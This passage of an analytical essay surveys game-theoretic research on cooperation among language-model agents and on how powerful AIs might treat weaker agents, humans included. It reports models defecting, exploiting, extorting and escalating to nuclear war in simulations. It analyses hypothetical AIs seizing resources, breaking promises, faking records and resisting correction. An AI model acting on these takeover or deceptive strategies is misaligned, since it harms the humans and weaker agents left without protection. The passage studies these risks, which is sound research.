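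r > (1 + x)/(3 + x).

This is about one third when cooperators are rare and one half when almost every agent cooperates. So agents that never defect can still spread if they find one another often enough. They cooperate unconditionally with their partners but are selective about who those partners are. They don't need to retaliate, because defectors mostly deal with other defectors.

A little evidence suggests that AI agents behave better when they need to be chosen. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents struggling to survive in a simulated world used 9–14% of their actions to attack others. When all the agents survived but had to compete for mates, the attacks stopped. However, they may have stopped because the agents no longer risked dying, rather than because they wanted to be chosen.

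*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models people who choose which AIs to help. Copies of an AI share software and hardware, so a single failure can disable many of them. If people are more likely to restore AIs that have treated them well, helping people improves an AI's chances of recovering from such a failure. Selection can then favour AIs that help, even though helping takes resources they could have used to copy themselves. But this works only if people can tell which AIs deserve to be restored, which takes effort, and if the AIs can't easily restore themselves. Strong penalties for bad behaviour don't necessarily help, because they can favour AIs that evade the checks or only appear to comply.

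Checking how AIs behave takes effort from the people who do it, while others share the benefits of better-behaved AIs. Lo and Zhao found that selection can therefore favour people who don't check, after which the AIs have less reason to help. Something similar could happen between AI agents. Suppose almost all of them are trustworthy, and checking a partner lowers an agent's payoff from 3 to 2.9 per deal. Agents that trust everybody then spread until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. Checking may therefore stay worthwhile only if agents occasionally meet a defector.

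Choosing partners also works only when both sides have to agree to deal. An AI can refuse to trade or share its code with a rival it doesn't trust, but the rival can still attack it and may be able to seize its data centre. To survive against unrestrained agents, a restrained agent therefore needs good defences, allies or a credible threat to fight back.

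## Language-model agents in repeated games and simulated crises

In the models discussed so far, agents choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. Real AI agents might not, and researchers have begun to test this by putting language models in similar situations. Most of their experiments use the prisoner's dilemma or a similar game, and a few involve unequal power or war. Many used language models that developers have since replaced.

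### The chance of another round

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 games of ten rounds each, 63 of them from the prisoner's dilemma family. They also paired GPT-4 with a simple program that defected in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine. After that first defection, GPT-4 never cooperated with the program again. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, GPT-4 defected in every round. But when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round 3.

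GPT-4's apparently unforgiving defection is hard to interpret. Game theory recommends defecting in every round when both players know which round is the last, so GPT-4 may simply have played the standard strategy.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) avoided most of this problem by ending each match at random. They ran seven tournaments, most with 24 agents made up of two copies each of two language models and ten simple strategies such as tit-for-tat. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next.

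If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, δ is effectively 0.9. The threshold for these payoffs is 0.5, so cooperation should survive a 10% or 25% chance of ending but not a 75% chance.

| Chance that each round is the last | Equivalent δ | How often Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | How often GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

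Gemini did roughly what the theory recommends and grew from two copies to 16. GPT-4o mini did the opposite and died out by the third phase. In one explanation of its choice to cooperate, GPT-4o mini wrote that the game had a 75% chance of ending, but that cooperating might build trust if it continued.

In another tournament, Claude 3 Haiku joined these two models, and all three cooperated more than 92% of the time. They differed mainly in how often they cooperated in the round after being exploited. Claude did so 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and all of these models are small and old.

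Newer models also respond to incentives. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. After accounting for other factors, the partner's strategy explained about 84% of the remaining variation in cooperation. All three models cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating is best whatever the partner does, though each model played it only once per condition. The models differed in how they behaved in the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible.

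In a pricing game from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the agents gradually built trust through mutual concessions, but that trust collapsed as the game neared its end. This effect is milder than the theory predicts.

### Programs that the other side can read

Agents that can read each other's programs could in theory cooperate even if they meet only once. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first checked whether language models understand such programs well enough. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even after the researchers replaced all meaningful names in the code with random strings.

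Agents running on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair of programs played ten rounds, after which both agents could see what had happened, read the other's code and rewrite their own. The agents did this ten times in each of ten runs. Some were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

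The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which type would spread if successful agents multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable, so which type spreads depends on the starting mix.

The other game was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for each coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Here the plain payoff maximizers took over whatever the starting mix.

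Program equilibrium probably explains little of the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first of the ten meetings and much less afterwards. They also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit-for-tat. This is evidence that language models can find ordinary reciprocity, which their training data almost certainly described. The experiment used only one model to write the programs and never had more than two players.

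### Paying for a public good

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were often worse at cooperating than ordinary models. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a shared pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share a pool, each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that contributed it.

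Each round, the agents also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that didn't. In the first group, a member could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
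| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The o1-mini agents often explained that contributing nothing would maximize their own payoff. That is correct for a single agent with no risk of punishment, but the o1-mini agents averaged 39.8 tokens a round, compared with 48.1 for the GPT-4o agents and the 52 that full cooperation would have given.

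The paper's title may overstate the role of reasoning. When o3-mini reasoned more, it contributed more, but the researchers could afford only one run at the high setting, compared with five for most models. They also deliberately gave the agents no goal, so some of the difference between models may come from whether they interpreted the instructions as telling them to maximize their own earnings. The game also changed the agents' identifiers every round, so an agent could punish a low contributor immediately but couldn't recognize it later. This rules out most of the reciprocity that the coexistence argument relies on.

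### Cooperation from mutual extortion

Language models learn about cooperation from human writing, so it is useful to compare them with agents that never saw any. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks to maximize their own payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Half of each network's games were against another learning network and half against a simple strategy that the researchers chose at random. The networks didn't know which kind of opponent they had. They ended up cooperating with each other, and Weis and colleagues traced this to three steps:

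1. Because a network meets many kinds of opponent, it learns to work out during a game what its opponent is like and adjust to it.
2. This makes it possible to extort the network. An opponent can reward it just enough to keep it cooperating, while defecting often enough to get the larger share.
3. When two networks try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards more cooperation, and further training strengthens the effect.

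The researchers tested these steps separately. They froze a network that had learned to adjust, trained a new one against it, and found that the new one learned extortion. They then trained two extorters against each other, and cooperation increased. They repeated the experiment with ten random starting points.

Cooperation collapsed in two variations, one in which the networks trained only against each other and one in which the researchers told them at the start of each game who their opponent was. In the second, a network facing another learner found out only that its opponent was a learner, not how it would respond to being exploited. Programs that read each other's code know much more, so this result seems to be only weak evidence against the coexistence argument, which assumes that agents understand one another.

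Training self-interested agents together doesn't always make them cooperative. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to get better deals as a buyer or seller. The model became better at bargaining but less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, they settled into aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and left the two with less in total than untrained agents got.

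### Unequal power and war

A search in December 2026 found no experiment with language models in which power shifts between agents over repeated play and the stronger agent can permanently eliminate the weaker one. But several studies have tested parts of this situation.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) had six models share a resource they could overuse. In three versions of the game, one agent had power over the others, and average overuse was 304% to 533% higher than among equals. The dominant agents generally overused the resource much more than their subordinates did, although Gemini 3.1 Flash was restrained in one version. The dominant agents kept their position throughout, so they never risked mistreatment by a successor. The simple model of power sharing also predicts that dominant agents would take nearly everything if there were no turnover.

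The pricing game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* suggests that small inequalities may matter less. Its agents held back when they valued the good about equally or slightly differently, but switched abruptly to selfish play once the gap became large.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested when four models would go to war. Each model played 20 games in each of four conditions, for 320 games in total.

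| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% |
| More actors | 81% |
| Agents know that there are exactly 10 periods | 100% |
| Agents can communicate | 42.5% |

Knowing when the game would end had the effect the theory predicts. Communication helped, as Millidge expects, but having more actors made war more likely, which counts against the hope that coalitions will keep the peace. The models also differed greatly. GPT-5 went to war in 96% of its games, while one more peaceful model's war rate rose to only 30% with more actors. But that model also went to war every time it knew when the game would end.

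*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a crisis between two countries, one of which has nuclear weapons and can destroy the other without retaliation. The researchers scripted nine rounds of escalation and asked nine models to choose only the final move, varying only the language of the prompt. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The scenario tests whether a model would eliminate a rival, but the game ended right after the final move, so it left out a patient agent's main reason to attack, which is what it would gain later.

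Hobbes's own solution has also appeared in a simulation. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), language-model agents that could rob one another began agreeing to obey whoever had defeated them, and moved towards a single sovereign. But the models' training data presumably included Hobbes, so the agents may have been reproducing his account.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on conflict. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose their actual move from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

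At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games. Without a deadline, it usually signaled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. It also reached all-out nuclear war twice, but only because the simulation sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war.

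Knowing when the game will end may therefore undermine restraint here too. However, Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, including one in which each side believed the other was about to launch a first strike. He acknowledges that he therefore cannot isolate the deadline's effect.

Being able to predict an opponent seems to help only if you predict restraint. Two copies of the same model might be expected to understand each other well, yet when Claude played itself, the game turned nuclear by turn 4 and was over by turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a different scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

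These games are a poor test of reciprocity, though, because neither side had much to gain from peace. Territory went to whichever side escalated more, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. The prompts also cast one state as the aggressor and often warned that backing down would be disastrous. Some scenarios described one state as rising and the other as declining, but the rules did not make the rising state stronger over time. In all of these games, the models reasoned, much like leaders considering preventive war, that they should act before the opportunity passed, but they were at least partly repeating what the prompt had told them.

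### Calculation, imitation or character?

A language model may cooperate because it has calculated that cooperating is advantageous, because it is imitating how people behave or write in similar situations, or because its developer trained it to be cooperative. The reason matters for the coexistence argument, since cooperation based on calculation should end when predation becomes more advantageous, while a cooperative character might persist.

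The best evidence for calculation is that some models respond to incentives as game theory recommends. Gemini stopped cooperating when further rounds became unlikely, and all four models in the war experiment fought when they knew which period was the last. But calculation can't fully explain the models' behavior. In the pricing game, an agent could calculate its payoff from its own action and the total of the others' actions. Yet agents cooperated when they could see each action separately and behaved erratically when they saw only the total. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites findings that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, can change a model's decision.

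Imitation would explain why a prompt's language affects how models play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested models on the same games in several languages. Arabic prompts led to the most unconditional defection, while French and Chinese prompts led to relatively high rates of unconditional cooperation. The languages ranked similarly for Claude, Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o. Translating a prompt doesn't change the payoffs, so a model that only calculated should play the same way in every language.

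Language models do not simply copy what people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), none of five small open models matched the human rate of cooperation. In the public-goods game, people mostly punished, while every model preferred to reward. Models could still be imitating what people have written about games, which includes a lot of game theory and Cold War strategy. This would make imitation hard to distinguish from calculation, since a model could reach the textbook answer either way.

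*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the best evidence for trained-in character. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, over 51,906 trials. The models behaved similarly in games of competition and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The best predictor of a model's cooperation was its developer. Developers probably train their models on much the same human writing, so imitation alone doesn't easily explain such large differences.

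Whatever character these models have varies between generations and from game to game. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI models, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. GPT-5 Nano is a small model, so some of OpenAI's fall may be due to size. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports payoffs for groups made up of copies of a single model, and no model was consistently the best at working with its copies. In the Weakest Link game, groups of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 5.00 and groups of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62. In a game about overusing a shared resource, both averaged about 1.1, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.05.

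The three explanations can all be true at once. Training might determine how much weight a model gives its partner's payoff, and calculation might then determine how it acts on that weighting. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human feedback and that a deadline could override that restraint, but he had no access to the details of the training.

Asking the models for their reasons doesn't settle the matter. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in 146 of 148 sampled explanations, but it also defected in the other two cases.

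Better experiments could separate the explanations by pairing a model with an opponent that never forgives a defection, then raising in small steps the chance that the game ends after each round. With the usual payoffs, a model that calculates should stop cooperating when that chance passes 50%. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2 instead of 1, it should stop at about 33%. A model that was imitating people or acting from a fixed character would be unlikely to change at exactly these points.

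Researchers could test for imitation by presenting the game as an unfamiliar story in several languages while keeping the payoffs the same. They could test for character by training copies of one model to have different attitudes to cooperation, much as Dhoot and colleagues did with attitudes to risk. The copies would have learned from the same human writing, so differences between them would have to come from the later training.

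The most useful test for the coexistence argument would let a model eliminate its rival permanently. A model that calculates its own advantage should attack more often when the game is likely to continue, as McBride and Skaperdas's human subjects did, and so might one that imitates people. If a model consistently refused to attack even when it would clearly gain by attacking, character would be the most likely explanation. But researchers would need to be confident that the model hadn't recognized the game as a test. Affonso's results also suggest that they would have to repeat the experiment with every new version.

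## Agents too weak to retaliate

Some agents have no good defences and no allies, and cannot credibly threaten to fight back. Humans could end up in that position if AI becomes far more capable than they are, and so could older or smaller AIs. Stronger agents might not want them as allies, just as no winning coalition needed the small agent.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that they would have no claim to justice and could not own anything. As Annette Baier notes in *Hume on Resentment*, he denied that our dealings with them would count as society, because society supposes a degree of equality. In his view, our compassion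 and kindness would be the only check on what we did to them.

Gentle usage might still give weaker agents a lot of protection. Sugden (2021) argues in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's vulnerability objection* that Hume's duties of humanity can be just as strict as his duties of justice. A father has to look after his children as surely as a debtor has to repay a loan. Duties of justice come from rules that benefit everyone who keeps them, while duties of humanity come from natural sympathy. This is not very reassuring if the stronger party is an AI, which may have no sympathy.

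Powerful agents may also misjudge who is weak. Hume wrote that European settlers in the Americas were tempted to imagine themselves as far above the native peoples as humans would be above his hypothetical creatures, who are too weak to resist, and that the settlers threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. A powerful AI could make the same mistake about other agents.

### What a bargain guarantees

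Mohseni uses a simple model to work out when humans would be better off than they were before AI. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. A share x is worth 1 − e^(−sx) to humans, where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI's help, s is higher, and humans get 0.63 again when sx = 1, so they need a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans need a tenth of them to be as well off as before.

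Suppose the AI has an insatiable goal and doesn't care about humans. Their power over it then depends on two quantities:

- θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help.
- γ is the fraction of its full output that humans could destroy if bargaining failed.

Without a deal, the AI gets θ − γ of its full output. If it gives humans a share x and they cooperate, it gets 1 − x. So it will agree only if

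x < 1 − θ + γ.

The right side is the sum of what the AI would lose if humans stopped helping and what it would lose if they fought. The table shows the resulting limit on the human share when s is 10.

| Output the AI can produce alone (θ) | Output humans could destroy (γ) | Limit on the human share | Value of that share to humans (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.99 |
| 95% | 2% | 7% | 0.50 |
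| 100% | 15% | 15% | 0.78 |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 0.39 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Once the AI needs nothing from humans, they can bargain to keep the tenth of its output they need only if they could destroy more than that. This becomes harder as the AI grows. Suppose it produces 1,000 units and humans could destroy 150 of them. The AI would lose less by leaving them a tenth, or 100 units, so a deal is possible. If its output rises to 10,000 units and humans can still destroy only 150, the AI won't give them more than 1.5%.

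Growth might also reduce the share of resources that humans need. If resources became a hundred times as productive in human hands, humans would need only 1%, and the power to destroy 1.5% would be enough leverage. But Mohseni points out that people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point. If humans have no leverage, giving them even a tiny share is a pure loss to an AI that doesn't care about them.

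The table gives the most that humans could hope for, but a bargain guarantees them only their disagreement point, which is much lower and may be worse than what they had before AI. Suppose that without a deal, humans would get 0.32, half of their old payoff. An AI with all the bargaining power would then have to offer them only 3.8% of the resources, which is worth 0.32 to them, even if they could destroy a fifth of its output. Both sides would accept this peaceful agreement, but humans would be half as well off as before.

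Being useful doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the AI could produce nothing without people, but 5% of the resources would keep them working. If the AI had all the bargaining power, it would give them only that 5%, which is worth 0.39. Mohseni also considers a hypothetical case in which AI gradually becomes more capable. Humans fall below their old payoff when the AI can do about 34% of its work alone. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until 67%, but the AI's bargaining power is already too great for humans to get one.

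Competition between AIs would help humans only to a limited extent. AIs that wanted human help would outbid one another for it, but none would offer more than the help was worth to it. If the help added 5% to an AI's output, humans could get at most that extra 5% in return, however many AIs were bidding.

Humans might also undercut one another. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same work from several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, even if the AI badly needs the work. A group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, does much better. In one example, such a group makes up 5% of the population and stays better off than before AI until the AI can do 92% of its work alone. Everyone else comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

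### How much goodwill would it take?

Without leverage, humans need an AI that cares about them for some other reason. Mohseni represents this by letting the AI put a weight α on the human payoff and 1 − α on its own output. Let κ be the output it could get from all the resources. Leaving humans a tenth costs it κ/10, and it gains the human payoff of 0.63 in return. So it will do this only if

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κ/10.

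α has to be above 0.94 if κ is 100, and above 0.99 if κ is 1,000. The exact numbers mean little because they depend on the units for the two payoffs, but the pattern shows why a little kindness may not be enough. As an insatiable AI gets better at using resources, the amount it has to care about humans to leave them some approaches complete devotion. This doesn't happen if the AI's goal is satiable, or if resources become more valuable to humans as quickly as they do to the AI.

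Competition could also eliminate this goodwill. If AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, one that leaves humans 10% of its resources will grow more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. Mohseni finds that generous AIs survive only if the expected penalty for being selfish is at least as large as the share they give away. If inspectors catch 20% of selfish AIs and take 40% of their resources, the expected penalty is 8%, which is less than the 10% given away, so selfish AIs still spread. If the inspectors are AIs from the same population, they also become less reliable as selfish ones multiply.

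### When the weaker party is also an AI

Mohseni's model is about humans and AI, but most of its bargaining results don't depend on the weaker party being human. Like the humans in the model, an older, weaker AI can't count on getting more than its disagreement point, which is what it would get if bargaining failed, and its leverage comes from being useful or dangerous.

An AI agent too weak to retaliate might need much less than humans do. It could run slowly, or wait in storage until there was computing power to spare. If it only wanted paperclips, it might not mind being replaced by a better paperclip maker.

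On the other hand, an obsolete AI would probably be easier to replace than humans, because a stronger AI could copy its skills. Copies of one model would also be identical suppliers, so a buyer could make them compete with one another unless they bargained together. Humans start with control of the power stations and chip factories, while an obsolete AI may control nothing. People might also feel less sympathy for it than for one another.

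### Treating inferiors as you would have superiors treat you

The statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, reportedly also proposed a rule for treating weaker agents. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing about the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had stated it. Vinge liked the rule but admitted that its game-theoretic payoff was hard to articulate.

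A powerful agent could gain from sparing weaker ones if a stronger agent might appear later and look at how everyone had behaved. Suppose a powerful AI with an insatiable goal can either leave a tenth of its resources to weaker agents or take everything. In each period, a much stronger agent arrives with probability h. This newcomer follows Good's rule with probability m, in which case it leaves the AI a tenth forever if the AI has always done the same for those below it. Otherwise, the AI gets nothing.

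In each period, then, the AI gives up a tenth in return for a chance hm of receiving a tenth in every later period. This is worthwhile if

δhm/(1 − δ) > 1.

For sparing the weak to be worthwhile, hm must be above 11% at δ = 0.9, but only above about 1% at δ = 0.99. Patience made agents more willing to eliminate a rival, but here it makes them more willing to spare the weak, because they give something up now and are rewarded later. If δ is 0.99 and a stronger agent has a 2% chance of arriving each period, the AI should spare the weak if it thinks the newcomer is at least about 50% likely to follow the rule.

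It is doubtful that the newcomer would follow this rule. By the time it arrives, the AI has already been kind or cruel, and rewarding the AI would use up resources without benefiting the newcomer. A newcomer concerned only with its own goals would follow the rule only if it expected someone even stronger to judge it in turn. An agent certain that it is the strongest there will ever be has no reason to follow it. If others can predict this, the agent just below it has no reason either, and so on down the chain, much as cooperation breaks down in a game with a known last round. The rule survives only if every agent that might have to follow it thinks there could be someone stronger.

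The newcomer also needs a reliable record of the past, and a powerful AI might be able to fake the record. The newcomer might also reward different behavior, such as wasting nothing on the weak, and a rule that rewards cruelty could be as self-enforcing as Good's.

Despite these problems, Good's rule is the most direct way for reciprocity to protect agents that can neither harm nor help anyone, because someone else rewards and punishes on their behalf. A very capable AI might also find it hard to rule out a stronger agent elsewhere in the universe. But the argument gives the AI a reason to be kind only if the AI has some idea of what that agent would want.

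### Rules that include the helpless

Peter Vanderschraaf argues that even ordinary self-interested agents could agree to protect those who can't contribute. He supports this with a game, described by Eriksson (2022) in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, in which agents repeatedly meet in pairs. One agent, the provider, has a good to divide. Its partner is either active, and can destroy the good if it dislikes the offer, or inactive, and can do nothing. Every agent is inactive some of the time.

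Under Vanderschraaf's rule, a provider gives half to any innocent partner, active or not. If it gives less, it becomes guilty, and other agents will then offer it nothing and reject whatever it offers them. Inactive agents can't punish anyone, so they depend on active agents to punish providers that give them less than half.

Sharing equally with inactive agents can benefit even selfish agents, because they will sometimes be inactive themselves. Suppose an agent values a share x at √x and is always either providing or inactive. Under this rule, it loses about 0.29 when it provides and gains about 0.71 when it is inactive, so it benefits overall if it is inactive more than about 29% of the time. (Eriksson reports the same threshold for one of the cases that Vanderschraaf considers.) An agent with an insatiable goal would benefit only if it were inactive more than half the time.

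Eriksson's main objection is that these agents could do even better by sharing with everyone except those who are permanently inactive. We can see this in a similar game of Sugden's, which represents working-class groups in Britain before the welfare state. When a member was too ill to work, the others took up a collection for them. In the game, anyone who refuses to pay loses the right to be helped until they contribute again.

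Suppose one of ten workers, chosen at random, falls ill each month. With each contribution, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. Two of the ten can never contribute. If the scheme helps them anyway, each of the other eight still gains an average of 1.2 a month compared with having no scheme. Nobody who can contribute gains by refusing as long as δ is at least about 0.45, so a rule that protects the helpless is stable once it exists. But the eight would gain 1.4 a month each if they excluded the other two, so selfish workers writing the rules from scratch would exclude them.

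*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) separates three easily confused worries. Rules for mutual advantage might be unable to protect the weak, might not guarantee their protection, or might be unlikely to protect them. An example like Vanderschraaf's shows only that protection is possible. For humans facing several powerful AIs, whether protection is likely matters much more.

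Sugden offers two reasons why people might include the helpless anyway. People tend to stretch rules beyond their original purpose, so "everyone who isn't ill should contribute" easily becomes "everyone who isn't ill should contribute if they can". It would also seem inhumane to turn away a colleague who couldn't contribute. Both reasons depend on human psychology. An AI that calculated every case separately might not stretch the rule, and AIs that could inspect one another could easily tell who was permanently helpless.

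Uncertainty about the future could protect some weak agents. Today's leading AI might be obsolete in a year, so it has a reason to want a rule that protects obsolete AIs, provided it expects later AIs to keep the rule for the same reason. This is close to Good's idea. However, it wouldn't necessarily help humans, because no AI risks becoming human. A rule that protected only obsolete AIs would insure AIs just as well while restricting them less.

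In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) worried about the opposite problem, that justice might be too inclusive. He thought that if it didn't require people to contribute, it might have to cover embryos and some nonhuman creatures. That seems a minor risk among selfish AIs, since someone has to give something up for each extra member.

### Leaving the weak alone

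Powerful AIs might leave humans alone because they would have better things to do. People could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but it is usually easier to swim somewhere else. They protect bees because bees pollinate crops, and they hardly think about plankton. On this view, most relationships between unequal species involve cooperation, avoidance or indifference, and we should expect the same from AI. Greater power would make it easier for AIs to destroy humans, but also to avoid them or work with them.

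Being able to attack isn't a reason to do so. But two of the three reassuring examples don't apply to agents that can neither harm nor help, because swimmers avoid jellyfish for their sting and people look after bees for their usefulness. Usefulness can also end. Mohseni notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

That leaves indifference, which protects the weaker agent only if the stronger one doesn't want its resources. People have cleared rainforests without any hostility toward the animals living there, and plankton might also suffer if we needed the sea for something else. The number of species that humans ignore is therefore weak evidence about how an AI that wants more land and energy would treat weaker agents.

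Mohseni agrees that humans would lose nothing if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. But an AI could also harm them without violence, by outbidding them for resources. In the model, if humans kept only half of their resources and had no help from AI, their payoff would fall from 0.63 to 0.39.

Whether an AI would want those resources depends mostly on its goal. An AI with a satiable goal might get all it needs from a small part of the world. An AI with an insatiable goal might ignore humans for a while, but it would eventually have a use for whatever they had. Mohseni finds that if humans want to be able to correct the AI, and not only to be left alone, they need some goodwill from it even when its goal is satiable, because it has a reason to resist correction.

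### Promises that nobody can enforce

Humans have power over AI now, so they might offer to let a young AI grow into a superintelligence if it promises them a share of what it later controls. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against such deals in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, because humans could no longer punish it, and that it probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake.

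The practical part of the argument uses much the same reasoning as the Foole's. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy to European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans and drove them off land they had been promised. The Europeans didn't expect the other side to be able to retaliate later. Concern for their reputation didn't restrain them either, perhaps because nobody expected them to treat distant strangers as they treated one another. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements, and that some rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously.

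Yudkowsky and Soares's view of honour is more speculative. They think evolution gave people a general dislike of cheating because it was too hard to make them honest only when their reputation was at stake, and they doubt that AI training would find the same shortcut. But cooperation differs greatly between developers' models, which suggests that training can at least influence it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, but they don't expect this to last once AIs become much more intelligent. They compare such an AI to an adult who no longer feels bound by promises made at the age of four. Experiments with today's models can't settle whether they are right.

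Even an AI that could make a binding promise might not get a deal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lab and its AI both knowing that a reckless developer is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy them all. Both would gain from a binding promise, but the humans couldn't tell it from an empty one.

They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so the buyer should pay only if there is at least an 80% chance that the car works. But the sellers can tell which buyers know about cars, and they offer the broken ones to those who don't. Similarly, an AI might keep its promises to agents that can check them and break its promises to humans.

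Such an AI wouldn't necessarily damage its reputation with other AIs, because they would know that they could check its promises and humans couldn't. So the ability to read decision rules may not help agents that lack it, even though it helped AIs cooperate with each other. A human who simply trusts an AI is like the unconditional cooperator that PrudentBot exploited. A weaker AI might read a stronger one's code better than a human could, but it would have the same problem if it couldn't work out what the code would do.

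Humans could ask the AI for tools to check its promises, but they would then have to trust the tools. They could also set up an outside enforcer. Mohseni recommends building ways to hold AI to future terms while humans can still stop its development, because terms set later would reflect the AI's greater power. But if the enforcer has to be another AI strong enough to restrain the first, humans depend on the second AI's goodwill instead. If the constraint is built into the first AI, the protection comes from its design rather than from anything humans could do to it later.

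For now, AIs are usually the ones that can't enforce a promise. In mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if users promised it $2,000, and some users made the offer without intending to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think this was wrong, although they doubt ChatGPT is sentient, because they believe in dealing fairly with anything that can make a deal. Reciprocity gave those users no reason to pay, since ChatGPT couldn't retaliate, but Good's rule might have if they expected a later AI to care how people had treated its predecessors.

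## Whether a stable bargain amounts to morality

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, have left each other's data centres alone for a thousand periods, and neither could gain by changing its behaviour. Steps 1 to 5 of the coexistence argument then hold, but step 6, the claim that morality consists of such rules, remains open. The bargain might explain why the agents leave each other alone, give each a reason to do so, or make it wrong not to. These are separate claims, and the main contractarian theories support some better than others.

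### Fairness as a way to choose between equilibria

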